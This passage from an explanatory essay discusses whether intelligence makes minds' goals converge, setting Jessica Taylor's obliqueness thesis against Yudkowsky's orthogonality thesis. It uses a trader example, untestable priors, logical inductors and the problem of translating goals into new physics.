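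Competent minds can differ even on some mathematical claims. The standard axioms, if consistent, neither prove nor refute the continuum hypothesis, a claim about the sizes of infinite sets. Mathematicians can accept or reject it without making an error in the design of any bridge. If basic moral claims are like the continuum hypothesis, intelligence alone won't lead a mind to them.

A realist can still hold that one prior over moral claims is correct and that the mind assigning H a low probability has the wrong one. That may be true, just as there may be a correct prior over emeralds. But even if the mind is mistaken, the argument for convergence still needs a reason to expect it to change.

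### Beliefs that work like goals

If competent minds can hold any opinion about untestable claims, that is also a problem for the orthogonality thesis. The thesis treats an agent's goals as separate from its intelligence, which includes its skill in forming beliefs. In 2024 Jessica Taylor, a former researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, argued that minds don't divide neatly into these two parts.

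Taylor rejects both the strong form of Yudkowsky's thesis and its opposite, which she calls the diagonality thesis. Under the diagonality thesis, final goals tend to converge as intelligence increases. Her own obliqueness thesis lies between the two. She holds that becoming more intelligent tends to change an agent's values without making all agents' values the same, and that agents don't separate into a part that reasoning changes and a part that it doesn't.

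One of her arguments is that we can often replace a difference in belief with a difference in value. Suppose two traders must each stock either umbrellas, which sell only in rain, or sunglasses, which sell only in sunshine.

| | Trader A | Trader B |
|---|---|---|
| Probability of rain | 1/2 | 2/3 |
| Value of selling umbrellas in the rain | 6 | 3 |
| Value of selling sunglasses in the sun | 4 | 4 |
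| Expected value of stocking umbrellas | 3 | 2 |
| Expected value of stocking sunglasses | 2 | 4/3 |

Trader B gives rain twice the odds that trader A does, but cares half as much about sales in the rain. B's expected values are therefore all the same fraction of A's, and both stock umbrellas. The same adjustment works for any choice whose results depend on the weather, so an observer who saw only their choices couldn't tell the traders apart.

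In this example, weather records would soon show which trader had the better forecast, but some beliefs can't be tested. Yudkowsky's aliens paid for paperclips in ordinary wealth, but Taylor suggests imagining that they pay in the far future, or perhaps in another universe. Suppose a mind cares only about human happiness and is certain that, in a universe nobody can observe, aliens make a million people happy for every paperclip produced here. It will fill the world with paperclips, just as Clippy would. No observation will change its mind, though its other forecasts may be excellent. Its choices would fit either a kind mind with a strange prior or a paperclip maximizer with an ordinary one.

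A defender of orthogonality can respond by counting beliefs that evidence can correct as part of intelligence, and grouping the fixed parts of the prior with goals, as things that can vary freely. Taylor anticipates this but doubts that any part of a mind's untestable opinions stays fixed. Her model is the logical inductor, an idealized reasoner that assigns probabilities to mathematical statements. It can end up with almost any probability for a statement that its axioms neither prove nor refute, but reasoning still affects that probability, because the inductor keeps adjusting it to fit its other probabilities. It also often can't tell in advance which statements will turn out to be undecidable.

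Taylor makes a similar argument about goals. An agent that wants paperclips has to recognize them, and as it learns more physics it will describe the world in terms of fields and particles. It must then decide which arrangements of these still count as paperclips. She knows of no satisfactory general method for translating a goal from an old picture of the world to a new one, so she expects an agent's goals to shift as its understanding grows.

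One of several objections from Taylor's readers was that the weak form of the thesis survives, because an arbitrarily intelligent agent could still have any coherent goal stated in terms of an accurate picture of the world. This seems right, since Taylor's arguments mostly concern which combinations of intelligence and goals are natural or likely, and the weak form requires only that each combination be possible.

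Her arguments have more force against the strong form. Yudkowsky accepts that this form would be in doubt if agents found it especially hard to keep pursuing any goal other than kindness to all thinking beings. But new physics makes "thinking being" at least as hard to define as "paperclip". If goals are hard to preserve, kind machines will have trouble keeping theirs too, and the difficulty gives realists no reason to expect Clippy to become good.

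Another reader thought someone might still find a general method for translating goals, and that past failures were weak evidence against it. They also asked whether Taylor's view made any practical difference, since people would still have reason to care which values a superintelligence ended up with. Taylor replied that people would have less influence over those values than they hope, and that whatever survived would be a translation that differs from the original human values.

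Nobody knows how closely the two kinds of change are connected. Taylor's guess, which she calls very rough, is that the angle between intelligence and values is only 3 degrees, which would bring the goals of very intelligent minds close together. One of her readers thought 60 degrees more likely. Taylor admits that it isn't clear what the angle would measure, and she denies that obliqueness would make superintelligent machines good. Even at 3 degrees, minds could come to share nearly the same goals because those goals are easy to state in advanced physics, whether or not they are worth pursuing.
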